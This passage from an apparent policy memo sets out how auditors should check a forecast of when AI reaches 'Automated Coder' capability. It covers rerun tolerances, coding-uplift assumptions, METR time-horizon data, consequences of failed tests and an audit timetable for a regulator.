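The tolerance in the first test depends on the number of simulated futures. With 5,000 futures and a probability near 27%, two correct runs differ by less than about 1.7 percentage points 95% of the time. The last test reduces AI's contribution from 1.7-fold to 1.14-fold, and it lets the regulator rely on METR's report without trusting the report's secret part. The auditors should also challenge the starting value for coding uplift. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated the effect of the best internal model on their own work at about 12-fold, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In Kokotajlo's simple model, starting from 12 instead of 2 would shorten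 the time until the Automated Coder from 21 months to 4.

The consequences of failure should depend on the test. If the rerun or the rebuild fails, nobody should use the forecast until the forecasters have found out why. If p falls below 27% only under one assumption, the regulator can still use the model, but the minister should know which assumption the decision depends on. Hiring 20 people now and 40 later might then be the better choice. A poor score on time horizons would be a reason to widen the range and lower p, but one year of data can't justify much more.

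A background briefing would need only the rerun and the log of parameters, about a week's work for one person. For a law that limits training runs, the government would also want a second team to build a separate model, and a legal power to see the developers' data on compute and algorithmic progress. It would need projections with and without the limit, because a forecast date for the Automated Coder does not show how far a limit would delay it.

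The auditors should report by 31 March 2027, which leaves three months for corrections before the decision, and repeat the main tests by 30 September. A yearly audit would be too slow because time horizons more than triple in six months at METR's latest rate and, if the forecasters are right, the Superhuman AI Researcher will exist before March 2028. The auditors should re-audit sooner if a new version of the forecasting model moves the median by more than six months or METR changes its tasks again. Kinniment and her co-authors warn that AI's research abilities are getting harder to measure, so by September the auditors may also have to replace time horizons as an input.
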